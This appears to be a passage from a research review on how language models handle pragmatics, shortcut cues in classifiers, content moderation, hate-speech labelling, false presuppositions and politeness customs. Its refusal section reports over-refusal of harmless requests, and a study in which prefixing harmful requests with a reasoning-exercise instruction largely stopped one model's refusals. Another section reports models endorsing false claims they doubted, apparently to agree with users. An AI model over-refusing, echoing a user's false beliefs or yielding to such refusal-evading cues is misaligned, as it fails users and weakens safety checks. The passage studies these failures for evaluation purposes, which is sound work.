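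Both studies asked only a question whose right answer was "drive", so a prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have looked like a complete success. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on both halves of the CORE-100 pairs, with four models. The prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, a list of the conditions that the goal requires, or a breakdown of the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity, which was already high, by 0.04.

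Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions seemed to help on HOB, where the share of questions it got right on all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same prompt barely changed its accuracy when the condition held, but it applied absent conditions 5 points more often. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable. With it, DeepSeek R1's selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53 because the model began to answer as if the condition held when it didn't.

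These results are evidence against the prompts as general remedies, but CORE-100 may not test them fairly. Models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply, so any reasoning in the reply came after the answer, and Jo thinks STAR is useless in that order. Li and colleagues also didn't test STAR or run their prompts on either Claude model Jo used. A paired version of Jo's experiment, with a gift card in half the trials, would show whether STAR helps a model work out the errand or just makes it recommend driving.

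### What happens inside the model

The pairs and distance curves describe how a model's answers depend on the question, but quite different computations could produce the same pattern. One network might associate washing a car with driving without ever inferring that the car has to be at the car wash. Another might infer this but give it too little weight against the short distance.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that models represent the condition but often fail to use it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two open models to tell whether the condition held in a question, much as Andreas did with types of author. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But they drew their scenarios from HOB and collected their data before CORE-100 was validated. If they used HOB's loosely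 matched versions, the classifier may have picked up differences in wording unrelated to the condition.

The researchers also tried to change the answers directly. They took a model's internal state after it read a question with the condition spelled out, and inserted it while the model processed the version that left the condition unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this made the right answer about 590 times more probable relative to the wrong one, with only a small effect on questions that had no such condition. In GPT-OSS-20B it did almost nothing. The researchers replaced the state at only one layer, so the information may affect that model's answer elsewhere in the network. The paper's title is too broad for an experiment on two models with opposite results.

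Li, Krishnan and Padman also found that prompts like those tried on CORE-100 made models apply absent conditions far more often, in all 40 combinations of model and prompt. The increases were much larger than almost any found on CORE-100, perhaps partly because of how the answers were scored. Li and colleagues used a single language model to grade free-form replies, whereas a fixed program read the choices in CORE-100. They also had another language model grade CORE-100 answers after telling it the original condition. In the versions where that condition was absent, the grader applied it anyway, as the models it was grading had done, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It made no errors when it wasn't told the condition.

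## Classifiers that rely on a cue instead of the task

People use language models to classify texts, for example to separate hateful posts from harmless ones, or patients with a disease from those without it. A classifier can do well by relying on a shortcut, such as a word that usually accompanies the right answer.

Suppose a developer wants to sort replies to invitations into refusals and acceptances, and collects 1,000 replies, 500 of each kind. The word "work" appears in 90% of the refusals, such as "I have to work", and in 10% of the acceptances, such as "I'll come after work". A rule that calls a reply a refusal whenever it contains "work" has an accuracy of

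½ · P("work" | refusal) + ½ · [1 − P("work" | acceptance)]

This comes to 90% on the training data, but it changes with how often the word appears in each kind of reply:

| | Refusals with "work" | Acceptances with "work" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Cue balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cue reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Test items usually come from the same source as the training data, so the developer would see a score of 90% and might not suspect that the classifier ignores every word except the cue. The weakness appears only on replies in which the cue is balanced across the labels or reversed.

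### Why training favours the cue

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trace the problem to the usual training objective, which is the average loss over all examples:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and ℓ is a penalty for giving the right label a low probability. Because the objective averages this penalty over all the examples, using a feature that helps with most of them lowers the objective a lot, even if the feature is misleading in the rest.

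The invitation example shows how much. A common penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right label. A classifier that gives both labels 50% has an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. One that looks only for "work", and gives 90% to the label it suggests, has an average loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

A single word therefore removes more than half of the loss. To reduce it much further, the classifier has to deal with the 100 replies in which "work" is misleading. It could learn what the replies mean, but a large network could also memorize many of the exceptions.

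### Inference datasets and the HANS test

Researchers first studied such cues closely in natural language inference, where a classifier labels a hypothesis as entailed by a premise, contradicted by it or neutral, as in the test about Larry's car. To build large datasets, researchers paid online workers to write hypotheses, and the workers fell into habits, such as often using a negative word like "never" to write a contradiction. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier could predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone, although the task is to compare it with the premise.

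In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS around another cue, word overlap. In MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that repeats its words. Every pair in HANS has this overlap, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not entail it. A classifier that relies on overlap scores about 50%.

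Korakakis and colleagues report that BERT, an early Google language model, gets about 85% of ordinary MNLI items right after training on the dataset. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), it scored only 52% on HANS, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, scored 74%. Korakakis and colleagues got 79% on HANS from the much larger T5-3B. Better pretraining evidently weakens the reliance on the cue, but T5-3B still got about a fifth of the pairs wrong.

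### Which cues a classifier uses

A cue in the training data doesn't necessarily affect the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava check whether it does in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, provided that the association also appears in a separate part of the data.
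3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still fits.
4. The researchers measure how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern suggests.

Of ten cues selected in MNLI, including several kinds of word overlap, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The one BERT didn't rely on was a premise containing "always" or "every" paired with a hypothesis containing "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but removing it didn't have the expected effect on either model.

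The edits also help to distinguish shortcuts from words that carry the meaning. In film reviews, some words are strongly associated with praise or complaint because reviewers use them to express their opinion. Replacing "wonderful" with "superb" keeps the meaning and the label, so a classifier that has learned the task should give the same answer. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 such cues, and removing them while keeping the opinion made no clear difference to BERT's answers.

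The method can find only cues that someone can express as a line of code, which excludes cues such as a sarcastic tone. When several cues occur in the same text, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one cue. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label.

### Sentence patterns as a sign of the subject

BERT and RoBERTa are small classifiers trained for one task, but Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models that follow instructions in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They suspected that a model may use a sentence's grammatical pattern to guess its subject area. If most questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model might give a geographical answer to any question with that pattern, whatever its words mean.

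To test this, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on about 21,600 statements of fact in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, used one pattern, and facts about artistic genres another. They then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern from a different subject area. The largest model's accuracy was as follows:

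| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The low scores in the right-hand column show that the model learned more than which names go together. Accuracy fell by more than half when a fact appeared in an unfamiliar pattern, but barely changed when key words were replaced with their opposites. The results for random words are less striking than the paper's best-known example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", because such nonsense usually prevented the trained answer in this experiment.

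The researchers created the link between pattern and subject themselves, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn such a link. To test whether existing models had learned any, they used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. When they reworded sentiment questions with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on wordings from its presumed training area and 36% on others. GPT-4o mini dropped from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

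Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. They also assigned a wording to a model's training area if the model had answered correctly with it. A near-copy of a wording that worked is more likely to work than a near-copy of one that failed, whatever caused the failure. So the drop shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on the wording, but it is weak evidence that grammar was the cause. The study also didn't cover models that reason before answering.

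### A patient's gender and habits

Relying on a cue matters more when someone may act on the label. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They asked each question twice, once stating that the patient was male and once female. The answer changed in 25% of cases on average, ranging from 10% for gout to 54% for hypertension.

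Only the prompt around the clinical notes changed, although the paper's abstract describes changing a word in the notes themselves. If the notes refer to the patient as "she", the male version of the prompt contradicts them, and that contradiction may have caused some of the changed answers. The researchers also treat gender as irrelevant to all 16 diseases, but some of these are more common in one sex, and the prompt asked the model to consider implicit evidence. A different answer in a doubtful case might therefore be reasonable, though that can hardly justify changing half of the answers about hypertension.

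A second test avoids both problems by changing the notes. The model had to say whether a patient used drugs, and 32% of its answers changed when the researchers removed mentions of alcohol and smoking. Drinking and smoking may be correlated with drug use, but the task was to report what the note said about drugs.

### Slurs that a writer quotes, condemns or reclaims

Content moderation classifiers are especially likely to rely on a cue, because a slur is often a sign of hate speech. But people also quote slurs to condemn them, and members of a group may use a slur among themselves to show pride or friendship. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists separate kinds of false alarm for posts that denounce hate by quoting it, posts that use a slur harmlessly, and posts in a dialect.

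The cleanest test in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) has 72 pairs of short texts that mix Hindi and English. One text in each pair uses a slur abusively, and the other tells people not to. A placeholder hides the slur in both, so a classifier that reacts only to the slur can't tell them apart. The best of several conventional classifiers, none of them a large language model, got both texts right in 82% of the pairs. It labeled all 72 condemnations as not abusive but missed 14 of the 72 abusive texts.

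This is better than reacting to the slur, but the classifier may only have learned a different cue. The condemnations contain phrases such as "mat bolo" ("don't say"), and a classifier could do well by looking for these. It might then miss abuse such as "Don't call her that, she's worse."

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because whether a slur is derogatory may depend on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, four general language models including GPT-4o, and Perspective API, an older moderation service, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

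The annotators and models may have disagreed partly because their tasks differed. The annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only defined the task for the models. Without knowing who wrote a post, a person might not be able to tell whether a slur was derogatory either. Some moderation systems also could not answer that question directly. For example, when LlamaGuard marked a post as unsafe, the researchers counted this as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although something else in the post could have triggered the label.

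Chance and Chang also added explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Such explanations may not help much when the missing information is the speaker's identity or relationship to the audience.

### Recognizing African American English

Moderation systems may mistake a dialect for abuse, and an assistant may misread it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested a more basic ability, recognizing the dialect's grammar. They asked about five features in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with African American speakers. These features include habitual "be", as in "he be walking to school", meaning he regularly walks there, and leaving out a form of "to be", as in "she fun".

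In the table, precision is the share of a model's detections that were right, and recall is the share of real cases that it found:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 74% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 49% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51% | 92% |
| Earlier classifier trained on such interviews | 78% | 70% |

The language models missed very little but raised many false alarms. When they didn't use reasoning, fewer than one in four of their reports of a missing "-s", as in "when he come down here", were correct. Only about 4% of the false alarms quoted words that didn't match the transcript. One model gave "we was" as an example of a missing form of "to be". The phrase is typical of African American English, but it contains the verb. The models may have been responding to general signs of the dialect and reporting whichever feature the prompt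 asked about.

A prompt that warned against false alarms raised the precision of Gemini with reasoning to 85%, with almost no loss of recall. The same approach reduced GPT-4.1 mini's recall to 75%.

The models could recognize the features but used them less often than the real speakers did. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked the models to continue the conversations, 5% to 7.5% of the new turns contained at least one feature, compared with 14% of 100 turns by the real speakers. Gemini with reasoning recognized the features best but used them least. A single linguist labelled the excerpts and no speakers of the dialect took part, so native speakers might disagree with some of the labels. The study also didn't test moderation, where a false alarm could get someone's post removed.

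### Refusals of harmless requests

An assistant also has to classify requests as harmful or harmless to decide which to refuse, and an alarming word can be a misleading cue. In one request from the data that Shaib and colleagues studied, someone asks for help to "bomb an interview", which normally means to do badly in it. The dataset gives refusal as the right response, and OLMo-2-7B refused close rewordings of the request. The researchers describe the request as benign but deceptive, so the word "bomb" may not be the only reason for the refusal. Replacing "bomb" with "flunk" would test how much the refusal depends on that word.

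The data that developers use to train refusals may also contain cues. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for cues in RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences between answers. In its safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the preference label with perfect precision. A reward model trained on preferences like these could learn to respond to the apology instead of the request, though the researchers didn't test this.

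The same kind of error can lead a model to comply with a harmful request. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B 1,000 harmful requests, and it refused 40% of them. When they put an instruction typical of reasoning exercises before each request, it refused only 2.5%. They suggest that the model had learned to associate the instruction's pattern with harmless tasks. But an instruction from mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%, which this explanation doesn't predict. A developer who measures only refusals of harmful requests would not notice a model that refuses too much, just as a test with only car wash trips would not expose a model that always recommends driving.

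### Labels for research

Researchers increasingly use language models to label posts, then use the labels to study questions such as how much hate speech different groups receive. They often validate a model by its overall agreement with human labels. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows why overall agreement may not be enough.

They tested four current models in September 2026, from DeepSeek, GLM, Hy4 and MiniMax, on an existing set of 3,728 short statements called HateCheck. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) between 95% and 97%. The set includes 421 sentence templates that name each of seven groups in turn, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. To find out whether a model treated the groups alike, Wang and Song calculated the excess error

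Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σₜ (eₜ,g − ⅙ Σₕ≠g eₜ,ₕ)

where T is the set of templates, and eₜ,g is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average over the other six groups. Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, a difference between groups can't come from one group having harder sentences.

For hateful statements about women, the excess error was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 missed, for example, "I really can't stand women like you." In their explanations, models treated such sentences as personal dislike when the sentences named women, but as hatred of a group when they named trans people. Hy4's explanations showed this contrast in 22 of 30 missed templates.

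The personal reading is possible for "women like you", since someone might say it in a quarrel with one person. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can hardly be about one person. The model's explanations may not describe how it arrived at its labels.

Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, did not close the gap. It also caused one model to overlook hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, a reader may well assume that a list is complete, so a researcher who wants immigrants included has to name them.

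Having several models label the same text only partly guards against error. Wang and Song found that all four models were wrong together 9.5 times as often as expected if the models' errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to count as hate speech although HateCheck does not. Models may therefore all agree because they share a definition that differs from the researcher's.

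Models can also disagree about definitions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and they usually chose the same label. 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same when the amount of detail in the instructions changed. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation between how often they cited each rule was 0.87 when they agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed. Two of the study's researchers compared the models' decisions where they disagreed, and did not always prefer the same one.

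### Are human labels better?

Human annotators make mistakes too. In the study by Dentella and colleagues, people got about 10% of simple comprehension questions wrong. The labels from Wang and Song's models differed from HateCheck's less often than that, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so a model may have seen it in training.

For research, it matters whether the errors fall evenly. Suppose that two groups, one of them women, each receive 1,000 messages, of which 200 are hateful. An annotator who mislabels 10% at random would count

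0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 800 = 260

hateful messages for each group. That is too many, but the groups still come out equal. Now suppose that a model raises no false alarms, misses 2% of the hate against the other group and misses 10% of the hate against women. It would count 196 and 180. The model mislabels only 24 of the 2,000 messages, whereas the annotator mislabels 200, but a researcher using the model's labels would wrongly conclude that women receive 8% less hate.

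Human errors aren't evenly spread either. Annotators from outside a community may misread its language, which is a good reason to ask its members about reclaimed slurs. As with implicatures, people may also disagree without anyone being wrong. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, cites work that treats such disagreement as often inherent in the material.

A researcher could have people label a sample from each group and compare the model's errors between groups instead of relying on one overall score. If the model misses more hate against women, the researcher can correct the count or use human labels for that comparison.

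### Rebalancing and editing the training data

A developer who can train the classifier has more direct remedies. In the invitation example, "work" is misleading in 100 of the 1,000 replies. If each of these counts nine times as much as an ordinary reply, the weighted data contain the word equally often in refusals and acceptances:

| | Contains "work" | Doesn't contain "work" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 450 × 1 = 450 | 50 × 9 = 450 |
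| Acceptances | 50 × 9 = 450 | 450 × 1 = 450 |

A rule that reads only "work" now scores 50% on the weighted data, so training no longer favours it.

Counting each apparent exception nine times makes labelling errors more damaging. If annotators mislabel 2% of the replies at random, they will label 18 of the 900 ordinary replies as exceptions and 2 of the 100 real exceptions as ordinary. About 16% of the apparent exceptions (18 of 116) will then be mistakes.

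The developer also has to know which replies are exceptions. Korakakis and colleagues find them by training a small, weak model, which tends to rely on the cue, and collecting the examples it gets wrong. They then blend the larger classifier's internal representation of an ordinary example with that of an exception that has the same label:

z = (1 − λ) · h(xᵢ) + λ · h(xⱼ)

h(xᵢ) is the representation of the ordinary example, h(xⱼ) is that of the exception, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. In the invitation example, this would mix "I have to work" with a refusal such as "I'm away that weekend", which weakens the cue but keeps the label the same. On test items designed so that MNLI's shortcuts fail, BERT's accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, while its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at about 85%.

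Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues they had found to rebalance the data. With one training method, BERT's score on HANS rose from 52% to 65%, while its score on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. On a set of online comments, another method raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and identity group from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Neither method was the best on both tasks.

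A remedy can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Using a third method, the researchers compared their own cues with a list of single words associated with toxic comments. For all eight identity groups, their cues made BERT more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned the group but less accurate on toxic ones. A moderation system using these cues would remove fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse.

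Developers can also break the link by adding edited copies of texts. For example, they could pair "I'll come after work" with "I can't come after work", so that the cue word appears under both labels. Language models can write such pairs cheaply, but in Ravuru and Srivastava's audit, six of 100 edits had the wrong label. The edits may also add new cues. If every edited refusal contains "can't", a classifier may learn that word instead.

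### Correcting answers without retraining

Someone who uses an existing model could try better instructions first, but these can lower accuracy. When Sakib and colleagues told their model to rely strictly on documented clinical findings, it corrected 13% of its errors but got 3% of its previously right answers wrong. Accuracy fell because right answers were far more common than errors. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model got 48% of its previously right answers wrong, though some of these may have been failures of format, since the researchers counted a reply without a valid answer as wrong.

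Their own method is a form of steering, which changes the model's computation while it runs. It estimates whether the model favours "Yes" or "No" at different layers. If an early layer and the last layer agree and the preference has grown enough in between, the method strengthens the early preference. If an early preference for "Yes" hasn't grown enough, the method pushes against it. If the layers disagree, the method doesn't change the answer.

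Steering corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong. The net gain was 201 right answers among roughly 17,000, or a little over one percentage point. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell most for hypertension, from 54% to 38%, but rose for two diseases, including venous insufficiency, where it went from 30% to 34%.

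The researchers tested steering only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering also requires access to the model's internal states, which a hospital using a commercial model through an online service usually lacks. The hospital can still ask the model the same question with the gender changed, and send the case to a clinician if the answers differ. But Sakib and colleagues found that some errors persist with either gender, and this check would miss them.

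## Producing an apt reply compared with judging one

A model judges language when it classifies someone else's text or picks an interpretation from a list, but chatbot users depend mostly on the replies it writes. Researchers often treat good results in either judging or writing as evidence of general pragmatic competence. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tests whether the two abilities go together.

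In people, producing an apt reply and judging one are related but separate abilities. Listeners can often guess a meaning from the situation, whereas speakers have to plan what to say and choose the words. A study of more than 100,000 young children in 16 developing countries, cited by Sieker and Zarrieß, found that children generally understood more than they could say. Adults may also notice that a remark is misleading without managing to produce a better one.

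### The same items in both roles

Sieker and Zarrieß used three tasks, with the same items in both roles:

1. In the false-presupposition task, models replied to German prompts on political subjects that took something false for granted. The replies came from two earlier studies, in which people had labelled each one as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. A reply was correct if it rejected the assumption. As judges, the models had to give such replies the same labels that people had.
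2. In the antipresupposition task, the models completed a short German story with "the" or "a", or with "both" or "all". If a bowl holds only one banana, for instance, "She ate a banana" wrongly suggests that there were others. As judges, they said whether a completed sentence was appropriate.
3. In the deduction task, the models filled in a colour so that a conclusion followed from some premises. As judges, they said whether a given conclusion followed.

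Fourteen models took the last two tasks, but only three took the first. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of them, as judge and then as writer:

| | False presuppositions, first set | False presuppositions, second set | Antipresuppositions | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | – | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 82 / 100 | 5 / 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 99 / 97 | 41 / 69 |
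| GPT-4o | 78 / 84 | 63 / 38 | 92 / 67 | 47 / 50 |
| Llama 8B | 44 / 16 | 43 / 21 | 32 / 45 | 51 / 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 / 2 | 38 / 10 | 96 / 60 | 56 / 48 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are much better at judging than at writing. The antipresupposition task supports this best, since ten of the 14 models did better as judges. The gap was widest in stories that required "the". Models tended to write "a" anyway, perhaps because the story had just used it, but they easily judged "a" to be wrong in a finished sentence. So a habit can make a model's writing worse without affecting its judgment. Similarly, the models that recognized the grammar of African American English used it less often than its speakers did. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word and made mistakes only as judges.

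The deduction task is weak evidence about pragmatics, because it doesn't require guessing what a speaker intends. It is also a poor test of judgment. Thirteen of the 14 models scored 56% or less as judges, where chance is 50%, and some scores mainly reflect whether the model formatted its answers correctly. Only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments were in a usable form, but nearly all of those were correct.

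The judges had an advantage on false presuppositions because their prompt stated the false assumption, whereas the writers had to detect it unaided. This is a sensible way to set up an automatic judge, and the judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) also supplies the correct information. But a model that can label a reply with this help might not have detected the problem without it. A fairer comparison would state the assumption in both roles or in neither. The judges also chose among three labels, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. Mistral, which rarely rejected false assumptions as a writer, scored close to this as a judge, so it did poorly in both roles.

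All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer test, *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), covers mock politeness, in which polite words convey an insult. GPT-6 Astra scored 90% at classifying politeness and 58% on a task with free-text answers. The tasks differed, so the gap may only mean that the second was harder.

### Does a correct judgment predict a good reply?

Sieker and Zarrieß also compared the two roles item by item. For each model and task, they calculated

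Δ = P(writes correctly | judges correctly) − P(writes correctly | judges incorrectly)

A Δ near 1 means that a model's correct judgment of an item strongly predicts a correct reply to it. In the first set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o wrote a correct reply for 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of those it misjudged, so Δ was 0.94. In the second set, the figures were 61% and 5%. For Llama 8B, Δ was negative in both sets.

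GPT-4o's high values may come from a bias in its labels. Suppose a model judges 100 of its own replies, 40 of which reject the false assumption, and answers "rejected" every time. It will be right about exactly the 40 good replies and wrong about the other 60, so Δ will be 1 even though the model has not distinguished good replies from bad ones. If GPT-4o judged its own replies, as the item-by-item comparison suggests, its scores on the second set imply that it correctly labelled about 95% of the replies that rejected the assumption but only about 41% of the rest. It therefore tended to label replies as rejecting the assumption when people judged that they did not.

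For antipresuppositions, Δ was mostly negative. GPT-4o wrote the right word in 64% of the items it judged correctly and in all of those it misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognizing an error may interfere with writing the right word. A simpler explanation is that the items differ in how hard they are to judge and to complete. Items that call for "a" are easy to complete because the models tend to write "a" anyway, but some models judged these items less accurately. Items that call for "the" are easy to judge but hard to complete. These differences would make Δ negative even if neither ability affected the other.

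### From noticing a false assumption to correcting it

Sieker and Zarrieß use the question "How old is the current king of France?" to show what producing a reply involves. The model first has to detect that "the current king" presupposes that France has one, and check this against the facts it has learned. It then has to choose whether to challenge the assumption or answer the question on its own terms, and finally phrase the correction. A judge who reads "There is no king of France" sees the result of all three steps.

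A model that can detect missing information may still miss a false assumption. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to calculate the value of 14 items without a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the question instead supplied an invented price of $3, it answered $42 without comment. That answer is defensible, because "given that" can invite the reader to suppose something. But in questions about a written passage, some models falsely attributed the invented fact to the passage.

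A model can fail to challenge a false claim even when its written reasoning expresses doubt. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests, with five versions of each claim ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims, averaged over the five versions. With the most forceful version, the range was 37% to 70%. The researchers read 240 replies in which two of the models supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model's written reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Some models may have treated agreement as what the user wanted. A user who demands an article does want agreement, but the model still has to decide whether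 to provide it.

A model that challenges false assumptions more often will also challenge more true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found this trade-off in almost every method they tried. They traced it to poor fact-checking, as models tended to reject whatever they could not confirm. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false assumptions but accepted only 76% of true ones.

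How much this matters depends on how common false assumptions are. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13% of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots. If each of 1,000 such questions contained one assumption to check, Gemini would correctly challenge

0.94 × 130 ≈ 122

false assumptions and wrongly challenge

0.24 × 870 ≈ 209

true ones. Most of its objections would be mistaken. When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13% figure, the best method was to ask the model the question directly, with no instruction to look for false assumptions.

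That ranking gives an error of either kind the same weight. But a user loses only a little time when a model objects to a true assumption, while a cancer patient may be harmed when it leaves a mistaken belief unchallenged. Wang and colleagues also expect false assumptions to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where users often lack the relevant knowledge.

A helpful correction also addresses what the person wanted to know. The model could say that France no longer has a king and offer the president's age instead. People usually soften unwelcome replies, for example with an apology, an explanation or an alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models refuse requests, which calls for similar tact. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, only 3% gave an explanation before refusing, and none of the models hedged. Bluntness may be less of a problem in a correction,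 because the user needs to see clearly which assumption was false.

### Telling a model what the user wants

Hota and Jokinen's *Implicature in Interaction* studied both the interpretation of indirect messages and the replies to them. The researchers wrote 30 messages of three types, which sought information, sought guidance ("My laptop is slow and keeps crashing"), or expressed a feeling ("I feel so relieved today"). Fifty-one people sorted the messages into these types and agreed only moderately. For a typical message, 72% of them chose the most common label, and for the most ambiguous one only 43% did.

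GPT-4o chose the label people chose most often for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, Mistral 7B for 16 and Llama 2 for 15. GPT-3.5 did so for 10, which is what random guessing would give.

In the next experiment, several models replied to each message with and without being given a description of its type, and 84 people rated the replies from 1 to 5. The description raised relevance ratings by 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the type of message. It raised quality ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points when the message sought guidance or expressed a feeling, but hardly at all when it sought information. Mistral 7B's replies were among the highest rated, although it had matched people's interpretation of only about half the messages. A model can evidently write replies that people like without being good at naming a user's intent.

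The researchers told the model the type of intent, so the improvement doesn't show that models can infer what users imply. They also told it what sort of reply to write, such as "actionable steps" for someone seeking guidance, and that instruction alone might have raised the ratings. At least one message asked outright for recommendations, which left little to infer.

Finally, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen picked these pairs from those whose earlier ratings differed widely, so the figure doesn't estimate how often users in general would prefer such replies.

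### Polite replies that are still wrong

Replying aptly can require knowing a custom as well as what the speaker wants. An Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreigner might thank him and leave, but the driver expects the passenger to insist on paying, as part of the Persian ritual of *taarof*. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 450 scenarios. In 70% of them custom calls for *taarof*, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, an employee should at first decline a coffee from the boss, but a chief executive should accept a traditional tea that an employee has brought for everyone.

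The models wrote their own replies, and GPT-4 compared these with the expected behaviour. GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts on 94% of 50 replies. Eleven people from each of three groups also answered 30 of the scenarios.

| | *Taarof* expected | *Taarof* out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

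The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom. They may have learned more about it than these scores reflect, since writing the prompts in Persian raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 37% to 69%. The English prompts already set the scene in Iran, but the language was evidently a stronger cue for these models.

A reply could also be correct for the wrong reason. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying because it was customary "for the man to cover the meal". The custom requires both men and women to insist, and the scenario did not specify the gender of the model's character. GPT-4o gave the expected reply 44% of the time when the other person was a woman and 31% when it was a man.

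Twelve examples in the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy where *taarof* was expected from 37% to 58%, and direct preference optimization raised it to 79%, nearly the native speakers' level. Accuracy where *taarof* was out of place also rose, from 63% to 70%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything.

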